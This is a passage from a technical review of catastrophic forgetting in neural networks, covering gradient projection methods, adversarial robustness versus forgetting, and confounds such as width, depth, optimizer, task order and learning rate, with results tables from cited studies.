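The weight change then has almost no effect on inputs in those directions, so the layer's response to task-A images hardly changes. However, task B has fewer directions left in which to learn.

According to Peng and colleagues, this projection deals with only one of the two products in the gradient, the one from the earlier layers. The first layer has no earlier layers, so its alignment comes entirely from the layers after it. In their experiments, projection lowered α from about 1,000 to about 100. Their remedy, backGP, applies a similar projection on the output side of each layer, which removes changes in the directions that task A's loss is sensitive to.

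They combined it with spectral regularization, a penalty that discourages low-rank weights, and tested GPM on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average final accuracy | Average drop on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 88.1% | 70.0% | 18.1 points |
| GPM with spectral regularization | 92.5% | 77.6% | 14.9 points |
| GPM with spectral regularization and backGP | 90.1% | 89.8% | 0.4 points |

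Across three projection methods and three benchmarks, adding backGP reduced forgetting by an average of 8.1 points and raised final accuracy by 5.9. Adding both techniques reduced forgetting by 10.8 points and raised accuracy by 12.7. BackGP lowered α without shrinking the updates or the average curvature, which supports the claim that it works by reducing alignment. These experiments also had more forgetting to remove than the original GPM experiments, where an older network forgot almost nothing on the same benchmark but reached only 72.5% accuracy.

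### What this means for similarity

Similarity between the tasks' data can't fully explain the alignment, since the alignment persisted after both the switch from images to language and the random rotation of the digits. Deeper linear networks also showed more alignment on the same data. But data similarity could still affect how large the alignment is.

They do make task overlap inside the network harder to interpret. If training on task A has left the early layers with only a few strong directions, almost any task B will produce activations in those directions. Measured overlap could then be high for every candidate task and depend more on task A's weights than on how the tasks are related. Activations also reflect only the layers before the point of measurement, so measuring them misses the half of the mechanism that backGP addresses. This may be one reason overlap measures that don't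 use labels predicted forgetting so poorly on natural pairs of tasks.

The curvature account also depends on how well the network has learned the old task. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested small networks on five two-class tasks from each of three image datasets. The main measure was the length of the vector produced by multiplying the old task's Hessian by the new task's gradient, which is large when the gradient points in directions in which the old task's loss curves sharply. Measured over the first 20 steps of training on the new task, this length had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the eventual rise in the old task's loss, provided the network had learned its tasks to about 97% accuracy or better.

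The correlation fell to 0.02 for a small network that reached only 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had a separate pair of outputs for each task. In that network, task A's gradient was still 94% as large as task B's, compared with 4% to 7% in the well-trained networks. Because the network had not reached a minimum of task A's loss, more than half of the damage came from the gradient, which the curvature measure ignores. When Kwapong used a pretrained network's features for the same photographs, accuracy rose to 97% and the correlation returned. But when all tasks shared the same two outputs, the small network's correlation was only 0.19 even though most of the damage came from curvature, and Kwapong does not explain why.

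### Changing the weights and changing the input

The analogy with adversarial attacks is exact in one special case. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by the matrix W. Adding Ax to every input, for some fixed matrix A, has the same effect as changing the weights:

$$W(x+Ax)=(W+WA)\,x$$

A network that tolerates every small change to W must therefore tolerate small input changes of this form. But an attacker can choose a different change for each image. Suppose two images are 0.1 apart and the attacker changes each by 0.5, in perpendicular directions. The two changes differ by 0.71, so a single matrix A that produces both must stretch some direction at least sevenfold. A network that tolerates small weight changes may not tolerate one that large.

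*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes this point and adds that flatness limits only the average change in loss over the data. If the loss on one image in 1,000 rises by 5, the average rises by 0.005. A network at a flat minimum can therefore still have adversarial examples.

Robustness to input changes doesn't guarantee robustness to weight changes. If later training reversed the sign of a two-class network's readout weights, every answer would flip, no matter how well the network had resisted attacks on its inputs. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) noted that few studies had explicitly examined robustness to weight changes.

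Forgetting and adversarial damage also arise differently. An attacker computes the gradient of the loss it is trying to raise, whereas training on task B never evaluates the loss on task A. Calling the task B updates an "attack" fairly describes where they land, but it doesn't establish that the same network property causes both weaknesses. Establishing that requires measuring forgetting and robustness in the same networks.

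### Forgetting and resistance to attack in the same networks

Ru and colleagues trained small networks on ten versions of MNIST, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and used a penalty that makes the loss less sensitive to small input changes. After all ten tasks, they tested the networks on ordinary images and on images altered by AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Drop on earlier tasks | Accuracy under attack | Drop on earlier tasks under attack |
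|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 36.8% | 66 points | 14.1% | 75 points |
| GEM | 96.4% | 1 point | 12.1% | 73 points |
| GPM | 97.2% | 1 point | 70.4% | 11 points |
| Double gradient projection | 97.6% | 1 point | 81.6% | 1 point |

GEM, which uses stored examples to adjust the direction of each update, almost eliminated ordinary forgetting, but the networks still lost nearly all the adversarial robustness they had acquired. A network can evidently keep its answers on old images while changing its answers on slightly altered versions. This is strong evidence against treating forgetting and adversarial weakness as a single problem.

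Double gradient projection, the method proposed by Ru and colleagues, protects both. It preserves the directions that GPM protects, as well as those that determine how each layer's activations respond to small changes in the input. However, Ru and colleagues used weaker attacks than usual, because at the usual strengths every method lost much of its robustness within two or three new tasks.

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) cites Ru and colleagues for the observation that projection reduces forgetting but makes a network easier to attack. In the table, however, both projection methods left the networks far more robust than training without protection did. The conflict Ru and colleagues do report is that the defence against attacks seemed to make several methods less effective at preventing forgetting.

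SHIELD shows more clearly that one method can forget more than another and still resist attacks better. It uses a second network to generate separate weights for each task, and it trains on the worst case within a small box around each input. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, SHIELD's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 34 points on average, compared with the 10 points that Krukowski and colleagues list for GPM. Under AutoAttack, however, SHIELD was 60.9% accurate and GPM 34.4%. The architectures and training methods differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

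Robustness can also be forgotten when the images and their labels stay the same. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) first trained networks to resist one kind of attack, then fine-tuned them against another, such as one that slightly warps the image. The networks lost some of their resistance to the first attack. Penalizing how far attacks could move the network's raw scores reduced this forgetting. Both stages used the same data, so similarity between datasets could not have predicted the forgetting.

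The best evidence for a connection comes from using adversarial changes as a training signal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on six tasks in sequence. Their method, AdvCL, combines three parts:

- It trains on small changes to the model's numerical encoding of the text, chosen to raise the loss.
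- It trains on changes that push the text's representation towards the average representation of the previous task.
- It penalizes representations that come too close to the current task's average.

Forgetting fell from 3.42 to 1.50 points on ordinary text, and from 8.78 to 2.76 points on average under five attacks. The first part of the method alone, which is ordinary adversarial training, reduced forgetting to 2.70 points on ordinary text and 4.04 under attack. Random changes of the same size reduced it only to 3.38 points on ordinary text, so the direction of the change seemed to matter.

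But forgetting rose and then fell as the adversarial training became stronger, whereas it should have fallen steadily if robustness itself prevented forgetting. It was 2.70 points with changes of size 0.10, 6.04 at 0.15, and 1.55 at 0.30. When the search for the worst change took ten steps instead of one, forgetting was 3.93, slightly more than without adversarial training. With only 200 test examples per task, some of these differences may be noise. Adversarial training may plausibly reduce forgetting, especially under attack, but these results are weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

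### Robots that remember tasks only under familiar conditions

Changes in lighting or camera angle also test robustness, but unlike attacks, they aren't chosen to do the most harm. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes affect Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained it, with replay, on four suites of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They then tested it on the old tasks under the training conditions and under seven kinds of change, including different backgrounds, camera positions, object layouts and wording.

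| Suite | Average drop in success, training conditions | Average drop in success, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 points | 40 points |
| Object | −0.5 points | 48 points |
| Goal | −1.7 points | 42 points |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 points | 16 points |

Both columns measure the drop from the success rate just after the model learned each task, so the initial difficulty of the changed conditions alone doesn't explain the large losses. Success under changed conditions often fell to almost zero after the model learned one or two more tasks. The replayed examples all came from the training conditions, which probably explains why replay protected performance only there.

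Ruiz and colleagues used linear CKA to compare the model's representations just after it learned each task with those at the end of training. Under the training conditions, drift was low throughout the model. Under changed conditions, the part that processes images drifted about as little, with CKA within 0.02 of its value under training conditions. Drift was slightly but consistently higher where the model combines images and language. It was highest, but most variable, in the part that produces actions. The exact gaps are uncertain because the recordings for the two conditions came from different versions of the model.

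Linear probes suggest that the model's representations still contained much of the information. Ruiz and colleagues trained probes on representations from the training conditions to predict the position of the robot's gripper or the object it was handling. These probes did badly under changed conditions, but new probes trained on the changed conditions recovered much of the accuracy. This resembles the mismatch between an old head and a drifted representation in image networks. However, the comparison is between two conditions in the same version of the model, so it doesn't show that learning later tasks caused the mismatch.

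The study covers one model, trained once per suite, and the link it found between drift and failure is a correlation. It still shows how much the choice of test inputs matters, because someone who measured CKA and success only under the training conditions would have concluded that the robot had forgotten almost nothing.

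## Architecture, task order and data as confounds

Suppose someone measures how closely six networks resemble a reference network, and how much each of them forgets. The numbers below are invented.

| Network type | Similarity | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 10, 12, 14 |
| B | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 30, 32, 34 |

Within each type, every extra 0.05 of similarity goes with 2 more points of forgetting, so the correlation is +1. Across all six networks it is −0.91, because type-A networks average 0.30 more similarity and 20 points less forgetting than the other type, and these gaps outweigh the small differences within each type. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation would still help someone guess how much a seventh network of unknown type forgets. But it would mislead anyone who picked the most similar type-A network to minimize forgetting,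 because that network forgets the most of the three.

Architecture, training method, task order and data can each confound the relationship between similarity and forgetting if they affect both. Most experiments measure only one of these effects, so arguing that a particular factor is a confound usually requires combining separate studies.

### Width and the length of training

Studies disagree about whether wider networks forget less. In the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues varied the width of their VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks enough to change the number of weights about tenfold. Wider networks did better on each task, but the drop in task-A accuracy hardly changed. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) found that wider networks clearly forgot less on two longer sequences. One had five tasks of handwritten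 digits, each rotated further than the last, and the other had 20 five-class tasks from CIFAR-100.

| Tasks | Width | Average accuracy just after learning a task | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 32 units | 95.5% | 36.9 points |
| Rotated digits | 2,048 units | 96.6% | 26.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 81.1% | 37.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Eight times standard | 87.5% | 29.4 points |

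Separate heads can't explain the disagreement, since both the CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 experiments were task-incremental. The number of tasks might explain it, but there is better evidence for the length of training. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for five passes through each task's data, while Ramasesh and colleagues trained for 30, enough for perfect accuracy on the training images. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that widening networks reduced forgetting over a sequence of tasks only when training stopped before the networks converged to high accuracy on each task.

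A fairly wide network may stay close to the nearly linear behaviour that the neural tangent kernel describes during a short training run, but it moves further away over a long one. *On the Disconnect* concludes that practical networks aren't wide enough to avoid forgetting by staying close to this behaviour. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider networks, which would reduce interference, but they measured this in networks with the same short training.

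According to *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025), Guha and Lakshman showed analytically in 2024 that widening a network helps, but by less as width grows. The CIFAR-100 results don't clearly show this pattern. Three successive doublings of width reduced forgetting by 2.4, 1.1 and 4.4 points, and each measurement had a margin of error of about 2 points.

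Width also affects similarity. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* cites earlier work in which networks that differed only in their starting weights were more alike the wider they were. So a study that pooled networks of several widths and trained them briefly would probably find that the more similar networks forgot less. If it trained the same networks to convergence, the correlation might disappear. We couldn't conclude from either result whether similarity itself affects forgetting.

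### Two theories of depth

Shan and colleagues predict that deeper single-head networks forget less, at least at first. They calculated forgetting for networks with one to nine hidden layers on sequences built from digits, letters, clothing and CIFAR-100 photographs. Forgetting right after the second task fell with each increase in depth. When the classes were split between tasks, forgetting fell because deeper networks had less overlap in relevant features.

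The advantage was smaller over longer sequences of tasks. When tasks differed only by a light shuffling of pixels, forgetting built up over more tasks in deeper networks. Its eventual level changed much less with depth than the initial forgetting did, and may be lowest at an intermediate depth.

Peng and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about depth, since harmful alignment grows with the number of layers in their linear networks. The two theories share almost no assumptions.

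| | Shan and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | ReLU, which sets negative values to zero | Linear |
| Hidden layers | Infinitely wide, hardly changed by training | Finite, approximately low-rank after task A |
| Restraint during task B | Very strong penalty on weight changes | None |
| Relation between tasks | Any | Task B is a random rotation of task A |
| Quantity predicted | Error on task A after task B | Alignment at the first step of task B |

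Neither model contains the other's mechanism. Infinitely wide random layers without ReLUs would preserve the dot products between inputs, up to scale. The similarity measures used by Shan and colleagues depend only on those dot products and don't change with scale, so depth would not affect the measures in a linear network. Peng and colleagues' mechanism requires training to make the weight matrices low-rank, which can't happen if training hardly changes them.

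The predictions also don't strictly contradict each other, because alignment is only one of three factors in the formula for the rise in task-A loss, along with the size of the update and the average curvature. A deeper network could have stronger alignment and still forget less if its update or average curvature were small enough.

Experiments with ordinary finite networks give little evidence that depth helps. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) found that fully connected networks with eight layers forgot more than those with two, and were only marginally more accurate on newly learned tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that depth had no benefit or did harm. They also constructed a pair of tasks on which a one-layer linear model forgets nothing but a two-layer linear network can forget, although both can represent the same functions. An extra layer can therefore cause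 forgetting through its effect on gradient descent, without any change in capacity. This fits the jump in alignment between one layer and two that Peng and colleagues observed, though none of these experiments tested whether alignment explains the harm from depth in nonlinear networks.

### How architecture and optimizer change CKA

The architecture and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) affect drift even without a second task. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a series of patches, on one dataset at a time. Training typically lasted 4,000 passes at a constant learning rate and continued long after the networks had fitted the training images perfectly. They computed CKA between each layer's representations at many pairs of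 points in training.

In the ViTs, representations stayed fairly stable for long periods and then changed quickly, with most layers changing at about the same time. These shifts coincided with changes in what the network was learning. It first learned general patterns, then memorized unusual or mislabelled images, and kept changing after it had fitted everything. In the ResNets, the shifts were more gradual and came at different times in different layers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produced sharper shifts than Adam.

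A comparison of drift across such networks could easily be misleading. If a study trains every network for 50 passes on task B, a ViT's CKA will be low if its sudden shift comes just before the cutoff and high if the shift would have come just after. The choice of layer matters more in a ResNet, where the layers change at different times.

Adam had another effect on the first layer of convolutional networks such as ResNets. Once these networks fitted the training data perfectly, their first-layer representations were closer to those of an untrained network than to their own when they had generalized best earlier in training. Sharon and Dar did not see this with SGD or in ViTs. They didn't measure forgetting, but optimizer settings may well affect that too, so a study that pools runs with different optimizers could produce a correlation like the one in the invented example.

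### What a symmetric score can't explain about order

CKA and subspace overlap are symmetric, so swapping the two sets of representations leaves the score unchanged. A researcher who uses one score for a pair of tasks will therefore predict the same forgetting for A then B as for B then A, even if the network forgets 20 points in one order and 30 in the other.

This limits how well such a score can do. Suppose a study includes both orders of every pair, and let r be the correlation between forgetting in one order and forgetting in the other. The best possible symmetric score would equal the average of the two, and its correlation with forgetting would be

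$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

If forgetting in one order is uncorrelated with forgetting in the other, r is 0 and no symmetric score can have a correlation with forgetting above 0.71. If r is 0.5, the limit is 0.87. A researcher could avoid this limit by measuring overlap in the network that has just learned the first task. A network trained on cats and deer will represent the same images differently from one trained on trucks and ships, so the score could differ between the two orders. The limit also doesn't apply to the directional transfer score described earlier, which is designed to depend on task order.

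Task order has a sizeable effect in longer sequences too. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (Bell and Lawrence, 2022) reports experiments with single-head networks that classified striped patterns varying in angle and spacing. Across 21 sets of three tasks, swapping the second and third tasks changed average forgetting by 11 points. In sequences of six tasks, changing the order affected forgetting significantly more than retraining with new random starting weights did.

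They then looked for orders that reduce forgetting. Their measure of distance from task j to task k was

$$c(j,k)=g_k^\top H_j\,g_k$$

where H_j is the Hessian of task j's loss in a network trained only on task j, and g_k is task k's gradient in the same network. The distance is large when the new task pulls the weights in a direction in which the old task's loss curves sharply. For each set of tasks, they compared the order with the largest total distance between neighbours, the order with the smallest, and a random order.

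| Tasks | Forgetting, largest distance compared with smallest | Forgetting, largest distance compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns | −6.5 points | −2.1 points |
| MNIST | −9.8 points | −5.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | −10.5 points | −4.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | −3.5 points | −2.6 points |

The difference from the smallest-distance order was significant on all four datasets, but the difference from a random order was significant only on MNIST. (For CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives the difference from the smallest-distance order as 1.1 points, but 10.5 fits its other comparisons.) Bell and Lawrence had expected the shortest route to be best. The result is also surprising given the evidence that updates along steep directions cause the most forgetting. This is possibly because how much of a task is forgotten by the end of a sequence depends on every task trained after it, while the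 distances cover only neighbouring tasks. Bell and Lawrence suggest that a long route separates the tasks and reduces the overlap between their representations, but they did not compare the representations to check this.

### Periphery to core, and the longest path

Li and Hiratani derived two rules for ordering tasks from a linear model like the one Hiratani had used for two tasks. The periphery-to-core rule places the least typical tasks first and the most typical last. The max-path rule orders tasks so that consecutive ones are as dissimilar as possible.

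The model is simple enough to work through by hand when all tasks have the same rule. Let ρ_ij be the feature similarity of tasks i and j, and number the tasks in the order in which the network learns them. The error on task j just before training on it, and the error on task k after the whole sequence, are

$$w_j=1-\sum_{i<j}w_i\,\rho_{ij},\qquad e_k=1-\sum_i w_i\,\rho_{ik}$$

and the total final error is the sum of the e_k². With two tasks this gives ρ²(1 − ρ)², the same as the two-example formula and the same for both orders. Order begins to matter with three tasks.

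Suppose B has a similarity of 0.5 to both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.25 to each other.

| Order | Errors just before learning each task | Total final error |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.203 |
| B, A, C | 1, 0.5, 0.375 | 0.200 |
| C, A, B | 1, 0.75, 0.125 | 0.066 |

The last order, C, A, B, is best because B resembles both of the other tasks. By the time the network reaches B, it can nearly do the task already, so learning it disturbs little. The reverse order, B, A, C, has the same similarities between neighbouring tasks but three times the error, so those similarities alone cannot predict the difference.

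In a chain of five such tasks, Li and Hiratani found that the worst order had about seven times the error of the best. They also tested both rules on two-class tasks from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each rule gave higher final accuracy than its opposite and than the average random order, and periphery-to-core did slightly better than max-path. In the linear model, however, periphery-to-core was not reliably better when the tasks' average correlation was only weakly positive.

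The two groups also differ on whether task order matters more in longer sequences. Li and Hiratani found that the advantage of periphery-to-core order over core-to-periphery order grew as they went from three CIFAR-100 tasks to seven. Bell and Lawrence found a smaller effect of order with ten CIFAR-100 tasks than with five CIFAR-10 tasks, but they changed the dataset along with the number of tasks.

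Many studies use one fixed task sequence, which makes task order a confound. Each task then has a fixed position, fixed neighbours and a fixed number of later tasks. If the early tasks also happen to be the least similar to the rest, a correlation between similarity and forgetting could be due to position alone.

### Shared images and shared labels

Separate networks can develop more similar representations when they share training data. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and classes, varying only the share of training images they had in common. On CIFAR-100, average CKA on test images rose from about 0.45 with no shared images to 0.57 with all images shared. On TinyImageNet, it rose from 0.49 to 0.61. The relation was weaker when they measured CKA on unrelated images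 such as handwritten digits, and it was almost absent in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct images.

Next they varied the share of classes the two networks had in common. CKA usually rose as the share increased, but on CIFAR-100's own test images it fell from about 0.76 with no common classes to 0.65 with all classes in common. The same networks' CKA on digits rose by 0.29 over that range. The choice of test images can therefore reverse the apparent effect of shared classes.

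Two networks that share classes also share images, so Li and colleagues built a dataset that separates the two. Each image contains a shape and a digit in some colour, and both networks see the same images with different labels. CKA was close to zero when one network learned only shapes and the other only digits. It was about 0.33 when each network learned two attributes, one of them shared, and about 0.65 when both learned all three.

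Shared labels thus seem to make networks more alike even when the images don't change. But the number of classes rose with the overlap, from 8 or 10 to between 80 and 100, and then to 800. A network that has to distinguish 800 combinations may need to represent more of each image, which could make two networks more alike for reasons other than a common task. Comparing two networks that both learned only the eight shapes would help check this.

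These experiments measured similarity, not forgetting, but shared data can also affect forgetting. As described earlier, a network forgets less of its first task if a later task shares classes with it, because the later task trains the network on those classes again. Suppose a researcher estimates task overlap by training a separate network on each task and comparing their representations with CKA. Shared images and classes would tend to raise the CKA score and reduce forgetting, so the two would be negatively correlated even if representational overlap itself had no effect on forgetting.

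### Training objectives and the choice of test data

A similarity measured on one dataset may not hold on another. *Objective drives the consistency* compared 64 pretrained vision models on 23 datasets. For each dataset, it computed CKA between every pair of models, then checked whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on the others. The pairwise similarities had an average correlation of 0.76 between datasets.

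How consistently the pattern held depended mainly on the training objective, and less on architecture and size. It was most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least for models trained to classify labelled images. Most of the forgetting experiments discussed so far use networks trained on labelled classes, so a ranking of networks by their similarity on task-A images may not hold on task-B images.

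*Objective drives the consistency* acknowledges that its comparison is confounded, because the models' objectives varied with their training data. For example, only models trained on images with captions used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, learned from labels. The role of the objective is therefore less certain than if every objective had been tried on every dataset.

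### Task difficulty and starting accuracy

The accuracy a network reaches on a task limits how much it can later lose. On a two-class task, a network that starts at 95% accuracy can fall by 45 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 65% can fall by only 15. Networks may therefore appear to forget harder tasks less only because they never learned them well.

Difficulty can also affect similarity. A task with many unusual images requires more memorization, and in Sharon and Dar's experiments, the start and end of memorization often coincided with large changes in the representations. Accuracy is also related to similarity between networks. *Objective drives the consistency* found that models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations on datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers. The relation was weak on broader datasets such as ImageNet, where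 many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations.

Differences in starting accuracy can hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues, the widest networks started with higher accuracy and still lost less. Guessing among five classes gives 20% accuracy. Of their accuracy above that level, the standard networks lost about 61% and the widest about 44%. Starting accuracy therefore can't explain the benefit of width in that experiment, and the raw drops in accuracy understate it.

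### Ways to remove confounds, and what they miss

The simplest remedy is to analyse each group separately, or to subtract each group's average similarity and forgetting before computing a correlation. In the invented example, this recovers the correlation of +1. Either method removes only the differences between groups that the researcher thought to define. If the learning rate varied among the type-A networks, that variation could still produce the correlation within that type. Each group also has fewer networks and a narrower range of similarity, and as with the CIFAR-100 transfer scores, a narrow range can weaken the correlation even when the relation is real.

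Another remedy is to compare networks only when they have the same accuracy on task A before learning task B, and preferably the same accuracy on task B afterwards. This makes their losses comparable and rules out the possibility that one network forgot less because it learned less. But researchers usually match accuracy by stopping some networks earlier than others, and this difference in training length affects both drift and the benefit of width. Equal accuracy also does not mean that two tasks are equally hard, since a network may need far more training to reach 90% on one than on the other.

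A crossed design tests every combination of the factors. With three architectures, all 20 ordered pairs of five tasks and five random seeds, it requires 300 training runs. Each architecture is trained on every pair in both orders, so differences between architectures can't be mistaken for differences between tasks. The researcher can also check whether the relation between similarity and forgetting has the same sign in every architecture. For full sequences, the number of runs grows quickly, because five tasks already have 120 possible orders. The researcher also still measures similarity rather than setting it, so other properties of the tasks may vary with it. If one pair of tasks has both more overlap and noisier labels, training every architecture on that pair will not show which of the two affects forgetting.

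Cui and colleagues (2022) proposed a correction to the similarity score itself, called deconfounded similarity. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels tend to get similar representations in almost any network, even an untrained one. CKA between two networks can therefore be high merely because both preserve the similarities already present in the inputs. Let K be the matrix of similarities between inputs in one network's representation, and K₀ the matrix of similarities between the raw inputs. The correction fits

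$$K=\alpha K_0+R$$

by linear regression and keeps only the remainder R, the part of the pattern that the inputs don't explain. The researcher does this for both sets of representations and computes the score from the two remainders. This α is the regression coefficient, unrelated to the alignment and load of earlier sections.

This should help when the test images contain obvious groups, such as dark night scenes and bright beaches, that any network would separate. It differs from the calibration by shuffling described earlier, which estimates the score that unmatched inputs would produce. The regression removes only a linear effect of one chosen measure of input similarity, so using another measure could change the corrected score. It may also remove similarity that the networks learned, such as a shared use of brightness. Architecture, optimizer, task order and starting accuracy can all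 still affect both the corrected score and forgetting.

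## What interventions show about cause

If a study finds that networks whose representations drift more also forget more, at least three causal structures could explain the correlation. Drift may affect forgetting, for instance by moving the representations of task-A images to where the old head misclassifies them. A common factor, such as the learning rate, may affect both. Or drift and forgetting may be two measurements of the same change.

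Three experiments would tell these structures apart. The table gives the result to expect if only one structure is at work.

| Structure | Reduce drift, same learning rate | Lower the learning rate, same drift | Retrain only the old head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift affects forgetting | Forgetting falls | Forgetting stays the same | Forgetting falls, drift stays the same |
| Learning rate affects both | Forgetting stays the same | Forgetting falls | Forgetting falls, drift stays the same |
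| Two readings of one change | Forgetting falls | Forgetting stays the same | Both fall |

If the learning rate affects forgetting only by causing drift, the results match the first row.

Existing evidence rules out the last row for drift inside the network. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a new classifier on the activations of a ResNet that had forgotten task A. Accuracy on task A returned almost to its old level, even though the layers below the classifier had not changed back.

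### When output change and forgetting are the same thing

The last row does apply to some measures of change in a network's outputs. One such measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let p_A(k) and p_B(k) be the probabilities that a network gives to answer k before and after it learns task B. Then

$$\text{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B)=\sum_k p_A(k)\,\log\frac{p_A(k)}{p_B(k)}$$

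*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if the network has fully learned task A, the KL divergence between its old and new output probabilities, averaged over task-A inputs, equals the later rise in cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Suppose 80% of some blurry photographs show cats and 20% show deer, and the network gives exactly those probabilities. If learning task B changes them to 50% each, the loss rises by 0.19, from 0.50 to 0.69, and the KL divergence is also 0.19. Because the two are mathematically equal, a perfect correlation between them would not be evidence that one causes the other.

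*TMS* (2026) proves a looser bound for accuracy, that a model's average score on old prompts can't change by more than the average of √(2 KL) on those prompts, with the two distributions in the opposite order. If KL is 0.02 for every prompt, a score between 0 and 1 can move by at most 0.2. Both results require inputs from the old task. A change measured only on the new task could fail to predict forgetting, so a successful prediction from it is more informative.

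### The learning rate as a common factor

The best evidence for a common factor comes from Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion parameters, on conversations with an assistant. They used a range of learning rates and compared the models at the same training loss, so no model fit the new data better than another. Higher learning rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability.

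Higher learning rates also caused more drift. Rofin and colleagues found CKA too noisy to be useful, so they measured the average angle between the main directions of a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning. At any given training loss, the angle was larger in models trained with higher learning rates.

Their explanation is that, within a single update, a longer step turns the representation roughly in proportion to its length but lowers the loss less than proportionally. Suppose a short step turns the representation by 0.010 radians and lowers the loss by 0.010, while a step twice as long turns it by 0.020 radians and lowers the loss by only 0.015. Lowering the loss by 0.030 then takes either three short steps, which turn the representation by 0.030 radians in total, or two long ones, which turn it by 0.040.

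Rofin and colleagues infer that models forget more because their features drift more. This is plausible, but their experiment varied the learning rate and left both drift and forgetting free to change, so the result fits either of the first two rows in the table. Choosing between them would require an experiment that fixes the learning rate and holds drift down by other means.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained small models on English until they reached a set loss, then trained them on Spanish to the same loss. Lower learning rates during the Spanish stage reduced forgetting, but replaying English text let models use a high rate without the forgetting it otherwise caused. A study that pooled runs with and without replay could therefore find a much weaker relation between learning rate and forgetting.

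### Freezing early layers and restoring late ones

In one experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues also intervened on the layers directly, by freezing the stages nearest the input while the network learned task B. Freezing the lowest few stages hardly affected accuracy on task B, so the network did not need to change them to learn it. Accuracy on task B does not measure how much of task A the network forgot.

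A separate experiment trained the whole network on task B, then restored some stages to their weights from the end of task A. Restoring the stages nearest the output, excluding the head, raised task-A accuracy far more than restoring those nearest the input. Another version restored the late stages and retrained them on task A, while leaving the early stages as they were after task B. Retraining only the last couple of stages brought task-A accuracy nearly back to its original level, and sometimes above it.

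When each task had its own copy of the last two stages from the start, all three types of network kept much of the accuracy they would otherwise have lost.

These experiments locate the damage in the late stages much more convincingly than a low CKA score there does, but they don't show that a fall in similarity causes it. Restoring a stage's old weights raises its similarity to the old network, but also reverses every other change that training on task B made there. Task-A accuracy would recover whether the stage had rotated its representation, lost a small but essential direction, or changed in some way that no similarity score measures. The recovery also depends on the early stages, because the restored late stages can only use inputs that resemble the ones they learned from.

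### Large weight changes without forgetting

A network can remember task A even when its late layers change, so the restoring experiment does not show that those layers have to stay fixed. In the rotation test of the frozen-feature model, described earlier, Ramasesh and colleagues made the task-B representations almost perpendicular to those of task A. The network hardly forgot task A, although its readout weights changed a great deal.

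In the two-example model, suppose task A's example is (1, 0) with target 1, and task B's is (0, 1) with target 10. Learning task B moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 10). This makes the weight vector about ten times as long but leaves the output on task A at 1.

The rotation is also an unusually clean intervention on task overlap because it leaves the images and labels unchanged and preserves the distances between task-B representations, so task B is no harder to separate than before. However, with frozen features, the drop in forgetting follows from algebra, so it doesn't establish how much overlap matters in networks whose features change. The counterexample also provides little evidence about drift, because the representations of task-A images did not change.

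### A predictor that led to an intervention

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found a predictor of forgetting and then intervened on it. The predictor is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers on the new task, so computing it requires no data from the old tasks.

One toy experiment used a version of MNIST in which the network indicates whether a digit is even or odd by answering with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many solutions are therefore equally accurate, but some are much closer to the original network than others. Researchers trained a small network on this task and on pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing.

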